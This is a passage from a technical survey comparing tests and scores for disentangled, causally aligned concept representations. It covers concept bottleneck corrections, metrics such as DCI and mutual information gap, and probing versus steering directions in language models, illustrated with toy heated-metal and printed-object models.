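Marconato and colleagues show that a representation can keep two factors apart even when one causes the other. In their example, an encoder outputs three numbers for a piece of metal: its temperature in Celsius, its temperature in Fahrenheit and its colour. Heating the metal changes all three numbers, while changing its colour directly changes only the third. Once somebody has set the colour directly, heating the metal no longer changes the colour number. They prove that the same independence holds for any representation that is aligned block by block, whatever the causal relations between the blocks. A representation can therefore be disentangled even when the factors it represents are not.

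Checking a representation takes more care when one concept causes another than when the concepts are unrelated. For example, one encoder might output temperature T and redness R, while another outputs T and R − T, the part of the redness that temperature doesn't explain.

| What somebody does to the bar | Change in T | Change in R | Change in R − T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heats it by 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
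| Paints it 1 unit redder | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Heats it by 1 while paint keeps the redness fixed | +1 | 0 | −1 |

Someone who tries one change at a time and knows nothing about metals would think R − T is the better colour number, because heating the bar doesn't change it and it is even statistically independent of T. They would need the third test to find out that it mixes two factors. Someone who knows that hot metal glows could reject it after the first test, because a number called "colour" should rise when the bar heats up. Marconato and colleagues treat this knowledge as part of what the words mean.

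The usual scores can also be wrong when one concept causes another. Suter and colleagues' method for estimating the effect of an intervention from observational data assumes that the intervention doesn't change the distribution of the other factors. For bars heated to 2, it would give an average redness of 0 instead of 2. Marconato and colleagues acknowledge that no existing measure suits factors that cause one another, and leave the problem to future work.

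### A machine without the arrow

In those tests, somebody changed the bar and the encoder then received a picture of the result. If somebody instead changes the temperature variable inside the machine and wants to know what colour the bar would be, there is no new picture, so the answer has to come from the machine's own causal model.

Marconato and colleagues describe a machine whose variables match a person's concepts one by one. The person's model has an arrow from temperature to colour, but the machine's model has none. To rule out such cases they define aligned causal abstraction, which combines the consistency condition of causal abstraction with the requirement that the translation be aligned block by block. Let H be the person's concepts, M the machine's variables and β the translation from H to M. For every set of concepts and every choice of values,

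$$\beta_*\big(p(\mathbf H \mid do(\mathbf H_I \leftarrow \mathbf h_I))\big) = p(\mathbf M \mid do(\mathbf M_J \leftarrow \mathbf m_J))$$

Here M_J are the machine variables that stand for H_I, m_J are the translated values, and β with a star means translating every possible outcome along with its probability. The consequences on the left come from the person's model, and those on the right from the machine's.

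Suppose that β leaves the numbers unchanged, the person's model is the pair of equations above, and somebody sets the temperature to 2. The left side then gives an average redness of 2. On the right, the colour variable keeps its average of 0 because nothing connects it to the temperature variable. The machine therefore fails, even though each of its variables has the correct name. Setting the colour to 2 would not have revealed the problem, because both sides would leave the temperature at an average of 0.

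### Choosing red bars and painting bars red

A collector who keeps only the bars with redness 2 gets a different set from a painter who makes every bar that red:

$$\mathbb E[T \mid R = 2] = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(T,R)}{\operatorname{Var}(R)} \cdot 2 = \frac{1}{2}\cdot 2 = 1, \qquad \mathbb E[T \mid do(R = 2)] = 0$$

The collector's bars are hotter than average because heat is one cause of redness, while the painter's bars are no hotter than any others. If the collector judges redness with an error whose standard deviation is 0.5, as in the noisy filters of Rajendran and colleagues, the average temperature of the chosen bars is 0.89. By contrast, bars chosen for a temperature of 2 and bars heated to 2 have the same average redness, 2, because temperature's only cause in this model is its own noise.

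The geometric account uses the collector's kind of data. This doesn't stop it from reading both concepts, since the theorem of Rajendran and colleagues allows any dependence between them. But such data can't show which concept causes the other. Consider a rival model in which redness comes first, with variance 2, and temperature depends on it:

$$R \leftarrow N_3, \qquad T \leftarrow \tfrac{1}{2}R + N_4, \qquad \operatorname{Var}(N_3) = 2,\ \operatorname{Var}(N_4) = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

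In both models T has variance 1, R has variance 2 and their covariance is 1, so the two Gaussian distributions are identical. A filtered dataset depends only on that distribution and the filter, so no number of filtered datasets can distinguish the models. One painted dataset would distinguish them, because forcing the redness to 2 gives an average temperature of 0 in the original model and 1 in the rival. Some methods can infer the direction of an arrow from passive data if the noise isn't Gaussian, but they need assumptions about the equations that the geometric account doesn't need.

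The missing arrow matters when steering a model. Suppose each step is written as a change in temperature followed by a change in redness. The average difference between bars chosen at redness 2 and bars chosen at redness 0 is (1, 2), so adding it to a representation makes the bar hotter as well as redder. Painting corresponds to (0, 2), and heating by 2 corresponds to (2, 2). All three steps exist in the same space, and one needs the causal graph to know which step goes with which action.

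### Correcting one concept in a bottleneck model

An ordinary concept bottleneck model resembles the machine without the arrow. It computes each concept value directly from the image, so when a user corrects one, the others don't change. Two other rules for handling a correction are possible. Suppose a photograph is so dark that the model falls back on the averages, 0 for both temperature and redness, and the user then corrects one value to 2.

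| Rule | Temperature after redness is corrected | Redness after temperature is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the other concept alone | 0 | 0 |
| Update by correlation | 1 | 2 |
| Update along the causal graph | 0 | 2 |

The right rule depends on what the user means. A user who corrects the redness is normally reporting a fact about the bar in the photograph, which is evidence about the temperature, so the estimate should rise to 1. If the user is instead asking what would happen if the bar were painted, the estimate should be 0.

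Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, update by correlation. In their example, a user looking at a yellow warbler corrects "primary colour: yellow", and the model should then also think a yellow crown more likely. Their network predicts a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for the concepts' scores, which it later turns into probabilities. If the user corrects the concepts in a set S to the scores η′, the means of the remaining concepts become

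$$\bar\mu_{\text{rest}} = \mu_{\text{rest}} + \Sigma_{\text{rest},S}\,\Sigma_{S,S}^{-1}\,(\eta'_S - \mu_S)$$

For the bars this gives 0 + 1 × ½ × 2 = 1, as in the table. The formula takes a score, but users answer yes or no. The method therefore picks the score that best fits the user's answer within a 99 per cent confidence region around the original prediction, so that a single correction doesn't outweigh the evidence from the picture.

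Before any corrections, this model identified 69.9 per cent of bird species correctly, compared with 67.7 per cent for a plain bottleneck that also passed on only yes-or-no values. Its accuracy rose faster than the other models' with simulated corrections, especially the first few. An older design, which predicts each concept from the ones before it in a fixed order, caught up only when nearly all the concepts had been corrected, and took 15 times as long to run. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) extends the approach to unnamed variables that hold information missing from the concept list, so correcting a concept can change those too.

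De Felice, Casanova Flores and colleagues (2025), in *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models*, object that such updates also follow accidental correlations. Their model arranges the concepts in a causal graph and computes each one as a weighted sum of its direct causes, with weights that depend on the image. Correcting a concept therefore affects only the concepts downstream of it. To get the graph, they run a standard algorithm that finds causal links in observational data but leaves some without a direction. A language model with access to relevant documents then gives those links a direction or removes them. For a biological signalling network with 17 true links, the algorithm made 17 mistakes alone and 7 with the language model. For a weather model with 66 links, it made 22 mistakes with or without the language model.

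Two of their experiments show how the graph helps. In the first, the models classified handwritten digits as odd or even. The odd digits were all green in training, whereas the even ones were all green in the test. Every model's encoder learned the false link between colour and parity, but the language model had removed the arrow between them from the graph. Once the researchers corrected the digit's value, the causal model reached about 90 per cent accuracy, the largest improvement of any model.

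The second experiment used photographs of faces and an invented hiring rule, under which attractiveness affected "qualified" and "qualified" affected "should be hired". Fixing the value of "qualified" should therefore stop attractiveness from affecting the hiring decision. With "qualified" fixed, the effect of attractiveness was 0.0 per cent in the causal model and 14.8 per cent in the stochastic model. The causal model's zero follows from its graph, in which the only path from attractiveness to hiring ran through "qualified". If that graph were wrong, the model could show no effect even though attractiveness still affected hiring.

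Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, combine a causal graph with the evidence from the image. Ideally, one would calculate how likely each combination of concept values is given both the picture and the intervention, but this requires a model of how pictures arise. They approximate it by multiplying two distributions:

$$\tilde p(a \mid x) \propto p_{\text{image}}(a \mid x)^{1-\alpha}\; p_{\text{graph}}(a)^{\alpha}$$

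The first comes from the image, with the corrected concept overwritten, and the second comes from the graph after the intervention and does not depend on the image. The number α sets the balance between them. On ordinary test images, Chen and Zhao's model and five others, including the two just described, performed about equally well. When Chen and Zhao altered the images in ways that were absent from training, such as turning them upside down, accuracy on the concepts in pictures of two digits fell from over 92 per cent to below 20. With one concept corrected, their model then beat the next best by 23 per cent at predicting the sum of the digits. On altered photographs of faces, with two concepts corrected, it led by 24 per cent.

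These are large gains, but the conditions suited the method. Chen and Zhao assume the graph is known, and they generated the digit pairs from their own causal model. On the altered images, accuracy kept rising as α moved towards 1, where the prediction uses nothing from the image except the correction. The result therefore mainly shows that a correct graph is more useful than an encoder that no longer works on the altered images.

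Neither team tested its causal method much on corrections to an effect, where updating by correlation should do better. Both teams corrected causes first, and De Felice and colleagues measured accuracy on the concepts downstream. Chen and Zhao motivate their approach with the example that knowing a patient smokes should raise the estimate for lung cancer. But learning that a patient has lung cancer should also raise the estimate that she smokes, and an update that only goes from cause to effect won't do that. For facts about the case at hand, updating by correlation is the right rule as long as the correlations still hold. The causal rule is better when they may have changed, or when the user is asking about an action.

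It isn't always obvious whether a model captures causal structure or only associations. De Felice and colleagues say the concept graph models that Dominici and colleagues published in 2025 capture only associations, but Chen and Zhao list the same work among models with causal structure.

### Concepts linked by meaning

Every dog is an animal, but being a dog doesn't cause anything to be an animal the way heat causes metal to glow. The dependence comes from the meanings of the words, so no experiment could produce a dog that isn't an animal.

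This is awkward for the causal account, whose definition covers every combination of forced values. "Dog" and "animal" can't be separate factors, because one of the four combinations, a dog that isn't an animal, is impossible. A causal model could instead have a single variable for the kind of thing in the picture, with the values "dog", "other animal" and "not an animal". The word "dog" would then apply to the first value, and "animal" to the first two.

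A causal arrow between "dog" and "animal" can't give a bottleneck model both of the updates it needs. If a user corrects "dog" to yes, "animal" must become yes, and if she corrects "animal" to no, "dog" must become no. An arrow from "dog" to "animal" produces only the first update, because setting an effect doesn't change its cause. For the same reason, the reverse arrow produces only the second. Conditioning on the correction produces both. Suppose 40 per cent of pictures show an animal and 10 per cent show a dog. Learning that a picture shows an animal raises the chance of a dog to 25 per cent, and learning that it shows no animal lowers the chance to zero. The Gaussian version of Vandenhirtz and colleagues can only approximate this, because it never moves a probability all the way to 0 or 1.

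Under the vocabulary-based account, both words can go in one block, since a person could easily predict how changing one would affect the other. The definition of leakage already allows for the overlap, which is 0.14 bits with the percentages above.

Geometry can represent the relation directly. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park et al. argue that the vector for "animal" should be perpendicular to the difference between "dog" and "animal". If "animal" is (1, 0) and "dog" is (1, 1), the difference is (0, 1). Moving from "animal" to "dog" then leaves the animal part unchanged, and adding the "dog" vector to something always adds "animal" too. The space still contains (0, 1), the impossible combination of "dog" without "animal", and only the data show that no object matches it.

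Two papers qualify the evidence for this picture. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out that Park et al.'s method works only for concepts that are a single item in the model's vocabulary, which excludes cases such as Babe Ruth being a baseball player. It therefore studies longer names, in the model's intermediate layers. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) derives a hierarchical arrangement from how often words appear near one another, in which the directions of greatest variation separate broad categories first and finer ones later. The paper finds the same pattern in large language models and concludes that it is real but doesn't require exactly perpendicular concept directions. A model could therefore have this geometry because "dog" and "cat" appear in similar sentences, without using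 the rule that every dog is an animal.

Causal abstraction offers a way to test whether a network uses the rule that dogs are animals. A network might first work out that a picture shows a dog and then use this to conclude that it shows an animal, in which case its "dog" variable causes its "animal" variable. An interchange intervention could test for this by inserting the "dog" activity from a dog picture into a run on a picture of a car. If the causal link exists, the network should now answer that the picture shows an animal. Another network might identify "animal" first and then narrow it down to "dog". The causal link would then run the other way, though both networks could be right about every picture.

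## Whether the accounts judge the same model differently

Each of the four accounts implies a test for a trained model, and so does the older idea that coordinates should be statistically independent. The tests are easiest to compare on small models whose factors we know. In the printed-objects example, size and redness again each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.8. A shop sets each object's price, relative to the average price, at twice its size plus its redness. Four made-up models each turn a picture into two coordinates and calculate a price from them.

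| Model | First coordinate | Second coordinate | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | size | redness | 2 × first + second |
| Blended | size plus redness | size minus redness | 1.5 × first + 0.5 × second |
| Scrambled | size, scrambled | redness, scrambled | unscrambles both, then as in the plain model |
| Half-used | size | redness | 2.6 × second |

The first three models always give the right price. The half-used model stores size but does not use it. Since large objects tend to be red, the best estimate of price from redness alone is 2.6 times the redness, which accounts for 82 per cent of the variance in price.

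The scramble adds 1.67 to values between −1.67 and 0, subtracts 1.67 from values between 0 and 1.67, and leaves all other values unchanged. No two values end up the same, so the coordinate keeps all the information about its factor, but the order of the values changes. For example, when redness rises from −0.1 to 0.1, its coordinate falls from 1.57 to −1.57.

### Five tests and their verdicts

| Test | Data and access it needs | What a pass establishes |
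|---|---|---|
| Independence | The coordinates for a sample of inputs, without labels | In similar data, one coordinate gives no information about another |
| Intervention | A way to set each factor separately, or labels for all the factors | Each coordinate responds to at most one factor |
| Alignment | The same for one reader's concepts, plus a check on the order of the values | The reader can give the coordinates her own names and predict which way they will move |
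| Linear readability | The coordinates, and labels for the concept | In similar data, a weighted sum of the coordinates gives the concept's value |
| Interchange | The ability to overwrite activity, a proposed algorithm, and inputs for which its variables are known | In the swaps tried, the output changes as the algorithm predicts |

The interchange test uses the shop's rule as its proposed algorithm, which takes size and redness as inputs and combines them. The alignment test assumes a reader who thinks in terms of size and redness.

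| Model | Independence | Intervention | Alignment | Linear readability | Interchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Blended | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes | Passes, if the swap may use rotated axes |
| Scrambled | Fails | Passes | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Half-used | Fails | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

No two tests agree on all four models, and no model passes all five.

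The independence and intervention tests give different results for every model. As an earlier section showed, the blended coordinates do better than the plain ones on the independence test because size and redness are correlated, even though each blended coordinate responds to both factors. The scrambled model also fails the independence test, because relabelling values one-to-one can't remove the dependence between two coordinates.

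The scrambled model passes the intervention test but not the alignment test. Only redness affects its second coordinate, which is enough for intervention, but the coordinate rises, falls and rises again as redness increases, so a reader couldn't use it as a scale. Alignment verdicts also depend on the reader's vocabulary. A shopkeeper with words for the sum and the difference, but none for size or redness, would find the blended model aligned and the plain one not.

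The blended model passes the linear readability test but fails the intervention test, while the scrambled model does the reverse. A linear probe can read redness from the blended coordinates, as an earlier section showed, but it explains essentially none of the variance in either factor when applied to the scrambled coordinates. A more flexible probe could recover both factors from the scrambled coordinates.

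Whether the blended model passes the interchange test depends on what the researcher swaps. An object of size 3 and redness 5 is stored as (8, −2), and one of size 1 and redness 2 is stored as (3, −1). Giving the first object the second one's size should produce a price of 2 × 1 + 5 = 7. Copying the second object's first coordinate gives (3, −2) and a price of 3.5, while copying only the size direction gives (6, −4) and the correct price of 7. In the scrambled model, the researcher can swap coordinates without rotating them first, because later steps undo the scramble whichever object a coordinate came from.

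The half-used model has the same representation as the plain one, so no test of the representation alone can distinguish them. Under the proposed algorithm, swapping size should change the price by twice the difference in size, but in the half-used model it changes nothing, so the model fails the interchange test. The same model would pass if the proposed algorithm were "2.6 times the redness". The result of an interchange test therefore applies to a model together with an algorithm.

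### What the common scores measure

Researchers usually report scores between 0 and 1 instead of verdicts. One of the best known is DCI, which Eastwood and Williams proposed in 2018 and which stands for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. It starts with a predictor that estimates each factor from the coordinates, and it records how much each coordinate contributes to each estimate. If pⱼᵢ is the share of coordinate j's total contribution that goes to factor i, and there are K factors, the coordinate's disentanglement is

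$$D_j = 1 + \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_{ji} \log_K p_{ji}$$

A coordinate's disentanglement score is 1 if it contributes to only one factor, and 0 if it contributes equally to all of them. Completeness applies the same formula to each factor's spread over the coordinates, and informativeness measures how accurately the factors are estimated from the representation. *DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues, 2022) added a score for how easily a predictor can use the representation, which would distinguish the scrambled model from the plain one.

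The disentanglement score depends heavily on the choice of predictor. For the scrambled model, a linear predictor would be useless, while a flexible one could give a disentanglement of 1. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022), in *GlanceNets*, used a linear predictor to measure alignment, because a factor that is a linear function of its own coordinate is both unmixed and in order. The converse is not true, since a coordinate that stored redness cubed would preserve the order perfectly, but a straight line through it would account for only 60 per cent of the variance in redness. Marconato and colleagues later recommended measuring mixing and order separately.

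*Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) introduced the mutual information gap. For each factor, the metric takes the mutual information between the factor and its most informative coordinate, subtracts the same quantity for the second most informative coordinate, and divides the difference by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over factors. The subtraction is meant to penalise spreading a factor over several coordinates.

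This reasoning can fail when the factors are correlated. Suppose people label each object only as large or small and as red or pale, splitting each factor at its average. In the plain model, the size coordinate carries the full 1 bit about whether an object is large and the redness coordinate carries 0.38 bits, so the gap is 0.62. In the blended model, the sum carries 0.67 bits and the difference 0.05, so the gap is again 0.62. A finer division of the factors would favour the plain model. *FAVAE* (2019) reports another weakness: the gap can be large when one coordinate holds every factor, because the runner-up then holds nothing.

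Suter and colleagues derived the interventional robustness score from EMPIDA, and the time needed to estimate it grows in proportion to dataset size. The table also includes the mean correlation coefficient, the main score in many of the recovery experiments described earlier.

| Score | Plain | Blended | Scrambled | Half-used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCI disentanglement, linear predictor | 1 | 0 | Undefined | 1 |
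| Mutual information gap, two values per factor | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Interventional robustness | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Mean correlation coefficient | 1 | 0.63 | 0 | 1 |

Even the choice of correlation coefficient can favour one account. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026), which uses these scores to judge learned causal abstractions, reports three versions of the coefficient. The ordinary version is unaffected by changes of scale and zero point, and the rank-based version is unaffected by any stretching that preserves order. The third measures general dependence, so it should detect the link between redness and its scrambled coordinate.

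Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, tested such scores on encoders they built by hand, so that poor training could not explain the results. They found that correlation between factors raises the mean correlation coefficient of encoders that mix them, in some cases to 0.97. For example, an encoder that outputs "twice the size plus the redness" and "the size plus twice the redness" would score 0.89 with uncorrelated factors and 0.98 with a correlation of 0.8. The coefficient also stayed at 1 when an encoder kept one factor out of ten and dropped the rest, because the coefficient scores only matched pairs of factors and outputs.

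Small samples are also a problem. A representation of pure noise scored 0.83 with only two examples per coordinate, and somebody who checks a 4,096-dimensional language model against a few hundred labelled texts has even fewer per coordinate. The R² of a linear predictor stayed near zero for noise, but it can't distinguish the plain model from the blended one. Joshi and colleagues conclude that no single score is trustworthy in every setting, and they recommend reporting a random encoder's score alongside the real encoder's.

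### Scores for concept models

Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation*, object that disentanglement scores assume one number per concept, although some concept models use several. The scores may also require access to the process that generates the data, and they penalize correlation between concepts. The labels are highly correlated in the bird photographs that researchers often use for concept models.

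Their alternative is to ask whether a learned concept predicts other concepts any better than its own label does. A purity matrix π records how well a small neural network predicts concept j from the representation of concept i, measured by AUC. A second matrix does the same from the true labels. The oracle impurity score for k concepts is the scaled distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{OIS} = \frac{2}{k}\,\big\lVert \pi(\hat C, C) - \pi(C, C) \big\rVert_F$$

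The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. A score of 0 means the representations predict the concepts exactly as well as the labels do. A second measure, the niche impurity score, measures information spread over several concepts. Calculating it involves removing the representations most correlated with a concept and testing how well the rest predict that concept.

The comparison of the scores used five made-up, correlated yes-or-no concepts and two sets of outputs. In the pure set, each output was a random number between 0.95 and 1 for "yes", or between 0 and 0.05 for "no". In the impure set, each of those ranges was divided into 16 slots, and the choice of slot encoded the other four concepts, so every output contained information about all five.

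| Score, in per cent | Pure outputs | Impure outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle impurity (lower is better) | 4.7 | 22.6 |
| Niche impurity (lower is better) | 66.3 | 72.4 |
| Mutual information gap (higher is better) | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| DCI disentanglement (higher is better) | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The older scores hardly reflected the difference, and the new one captured only part of it. The definition implies that a network that decoded the slots perfectly would have given an oracle impurity of about 75 per cent, so the networks in the experiment recovered only part of the leaked information. A low impurity score therefore shows that a particular kind of network couldn't recover leaked information, but a stronger one still might.

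Impurity also changed the effect of correcting concepts by hand. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared two bottleneck models with similar accuracy on images of simple shapes. One passed on probabilities between 0 and 1, while the other passed on unrestricted numbers and had higher impurity. Correcting randomly chosen concepts improved the first model's answers and made the second's much worse. Concept whitening trains on concept labels, but its representations were at least as impure as those of some unsupervised methods.

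In an earlier comparison of the two traditions, *Is Disentanglement All You Need?*, Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2021) measured how many labels models from each tradition needed to learn concepts. They trained concept bottleneck models and weakly supervised autoencoders on two sets of computer-drawn images. The autoencoders learned from paired images, as Ada-GVAE does. Both kinds of model needed labels for almost 40 per cent of the training images before their average accuracy on the concepts passed 60 per cent, and the bottleneck models needed fewer labels overall.

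A third method used only 500 labelled images to extract concepts from a network already trained on some task. It worked well for concepts the task depended on. It recovered shape accurately when the task was to name the shape, but its accuracy fell when the task depended only loosely on shape and size. The autoencoders had a different weakness: they were sensitive to what Kazhdan and colleagues call loud concepts, which change many pixels. When the objects' positions varied widely, the autoencoders learned the other concepts much less well, while the bottleneck models were far less affected.

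These results help estimate the cost of labels, but they don't show which models kept their concepts apart. For the autoencoders, the researchers trained a flexible predictor on the whole representation, and such a predictor could also do well on the blended and scrambled models. Kazhdan and colleagues also argue that the labels people supply for disentanglement are really concepts, because annotators report what they perceive, not the factors that generated the image. If so, a high score against human labels doesn't show that a model has found the true factors.

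### Readable, steerable and used concepts in language models

In a language model, researchers can compare how well a direction reads a concept with how well it changes the model's behaviour. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, did this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They tested a continuous range of directions,

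$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

where Δμ is the average difference between texts with the concept and texts without it, and Σ_W describes how the texts vary within each group. A small λ makes the direction discount variation unrelated to the concept, which helps a probe. As λ grows, the direction approaches the average difference. They compared all directions at strengths that disturbed the model's predictions on neutral text equally, so that no direction could win just by pushing harder.

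The best directions for reading had an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the average difference. The best directions for steering were nearer the average difference in all six combinations of model and concept. For truthfulness, steering with the best probe had only 21 to 64 per cent of the effect of steering with the average difference. For sentiment, the probe steered about as well as the average difference, and a direction between the two did 27 to 56 per cent better than the average difference. Most of that advantage disappeared when the researchers used the same kind of text for reading and steering. The separation between the best reading and steering directions was more consistent, holding in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. It agrees with the earlier TruthfulQA result, and the control for side effects removes one of the doubts about that result.

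Part of the explanation may be that probes rely on directions with little influence on later layers. When *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the most influence, steering improved by a median of 118 per cent in a Gemma model but only 17 per cent in a Llama model, while median accuracy in detecting concepts fell from 93.8 to 90.4 per cent. *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) finds that, in models that handle several kinds of input, steering generally works best before the layer where a concept is easiest to read. By that later layer, the next word may already be determined.

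Benchmarks rank interpretability methods on these abilities, mostly with different tests:

- *RAVEL* (2024) tests whether a method can change one attribute of an entity without changing the others. For example, it might move Paris to another country while leaving the language spoken there alone. Of five families of methods tried on Llama2-7B, a version of distributed alignment search that trains on several such goals at once did best.
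- The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, by Mueller, Geiger and Wiegreffe (2025), in *MIB*, tests whether a method can find the variables of a proposed algorithm, using interventions on the model. Distributed alignment search did best, and the features of sparse autoencoders were no better than individual neurons.
- *AxBench* (2025) includes a steering test in which a language model rates, from 0 to 2, how clearly a concept appears in the steered text. It reports that simple baselines do better than sparse autoencoders.
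- *SAEBench* (2025) evaluates sparse autoencoders in several ways, including the attribute test from RAVEL. Another of its tests predicts a property from only a few dictionary entries, to see whether the property has entries of its own.

Distributed alignment search had an advantage in the first two because its training resembles the test. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that later entries to the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark did better with nonlinear maps. But Sutter and colleagues proved that unrestricted maps can fit any algorithm to a network that solves the task, so a higher score from a more flexible map may not mean a better account of the network.

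It isn't settled how well sparse autoencoders work. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) reports, in reply to AxBench, that sparse autoencoders can outperform the simple baselines under the same kind of rating on a Gemma model. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) argue that existing benchmarks on language models are too noisy to distinguish better designs from worse ones, and they offer artificial data with known features instead. Those features are linear by construction, so a design that fails on them is unlikely to work on a real model, but one that succeeds could still fail there.

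### Do the tests conflict?

The accounts arguably don't judge the same model differently, because each column of the verdict table answers a separate question and all twenty verdicts can be true together. In the half-used model, for example, a probe recovers size and a swap shows that size has no effect, and both results are correct. Marconato and colleagues treat alignment and faithfulness as independent properties for a similar reason. On this view, the disputes come from using the word "disentangled" for several properties.

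But a user deciding whether to trust an explanation can't treat the questions separately. Suppose the half-used model gives an object a high price and its explanation is "because it is large and red". The size coordinate tracks only size, rises when size rises, and is easy to read. The explanation is still half false, and passing those three tests doesn't make up for failing the fourth. A developer who reports only the tests a model passes could mislead the user without stating anything untrue.

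The requirements sometimes compete. When factors are correlated, for instance, a training penalty that favours independence makes the intervention test harder to pass. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, using a single direction for both reading and steering would have meant losing some performance at one of them. For most of the other pairs, a model like the plain one can pass both tests, so the choice between them depends mainly on which one somebody has the time and access to run.

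### Which test for which purpose

An auditor who wants to know whether a model's answers depend on a stored property, such as an applicant's sex, needs to intervene on the model's activity. A successful probe would wrongly suggest that the half-used model depends on size, and a failed linear probe would wrongly suggest that the scrambled model doesn't. Even an interchange test doesn't show whether outcomes differ between groups. The half-used model ignores size, yet its price rises by 2.08 on average for each unit of size because larger objects tend to be redder. The auditor can find such differences by comparing the groups' outputs directly.

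When people correct concepts by hand, alignment and purity matter most, along with evidence that the output uses the corrected concept. If someone enters a redness of 1 in the scrambled model, the later steps treat the object as having a redness of −0.67. In the half-used model, correcting the size has no effect. The most direct test is to correct concepts on examples with known answers and see whether the predictions improve, as Koh and colleagues did. Testing one concept at a time and then several together would also catch some leaks that impurity scores miss.

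Directions meant for steering should be tested by steering, preferably with side effects held fixed and other concepts checked separately. Linear readability helps find candidate directions but is a poor way to choose among them. Sadeghi and Becker point out that equal disturbance on neutral text doesn't guarantee equal disturbance on the task, so the check should include texts like those the model will process in use.

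How well a model predicts under new conditions depends on how its output responds when factors that used to change together start to change separately. Suppose a new printer removes the correlation between size and redness but leaves their variances unchanged. The half-used model's average squared error is then 6.56, worse than the 5 from always guessing the average price. The blended model's coordinates fail the intervention test, but it still predicts every price exactly because it stores both factors and combines them correctly. The most informative test here is therefore to change one factor at a time in the input and compare the model's output with the true result. When nobody can change the factors, the best substitute is data from a place where their correlation is different.
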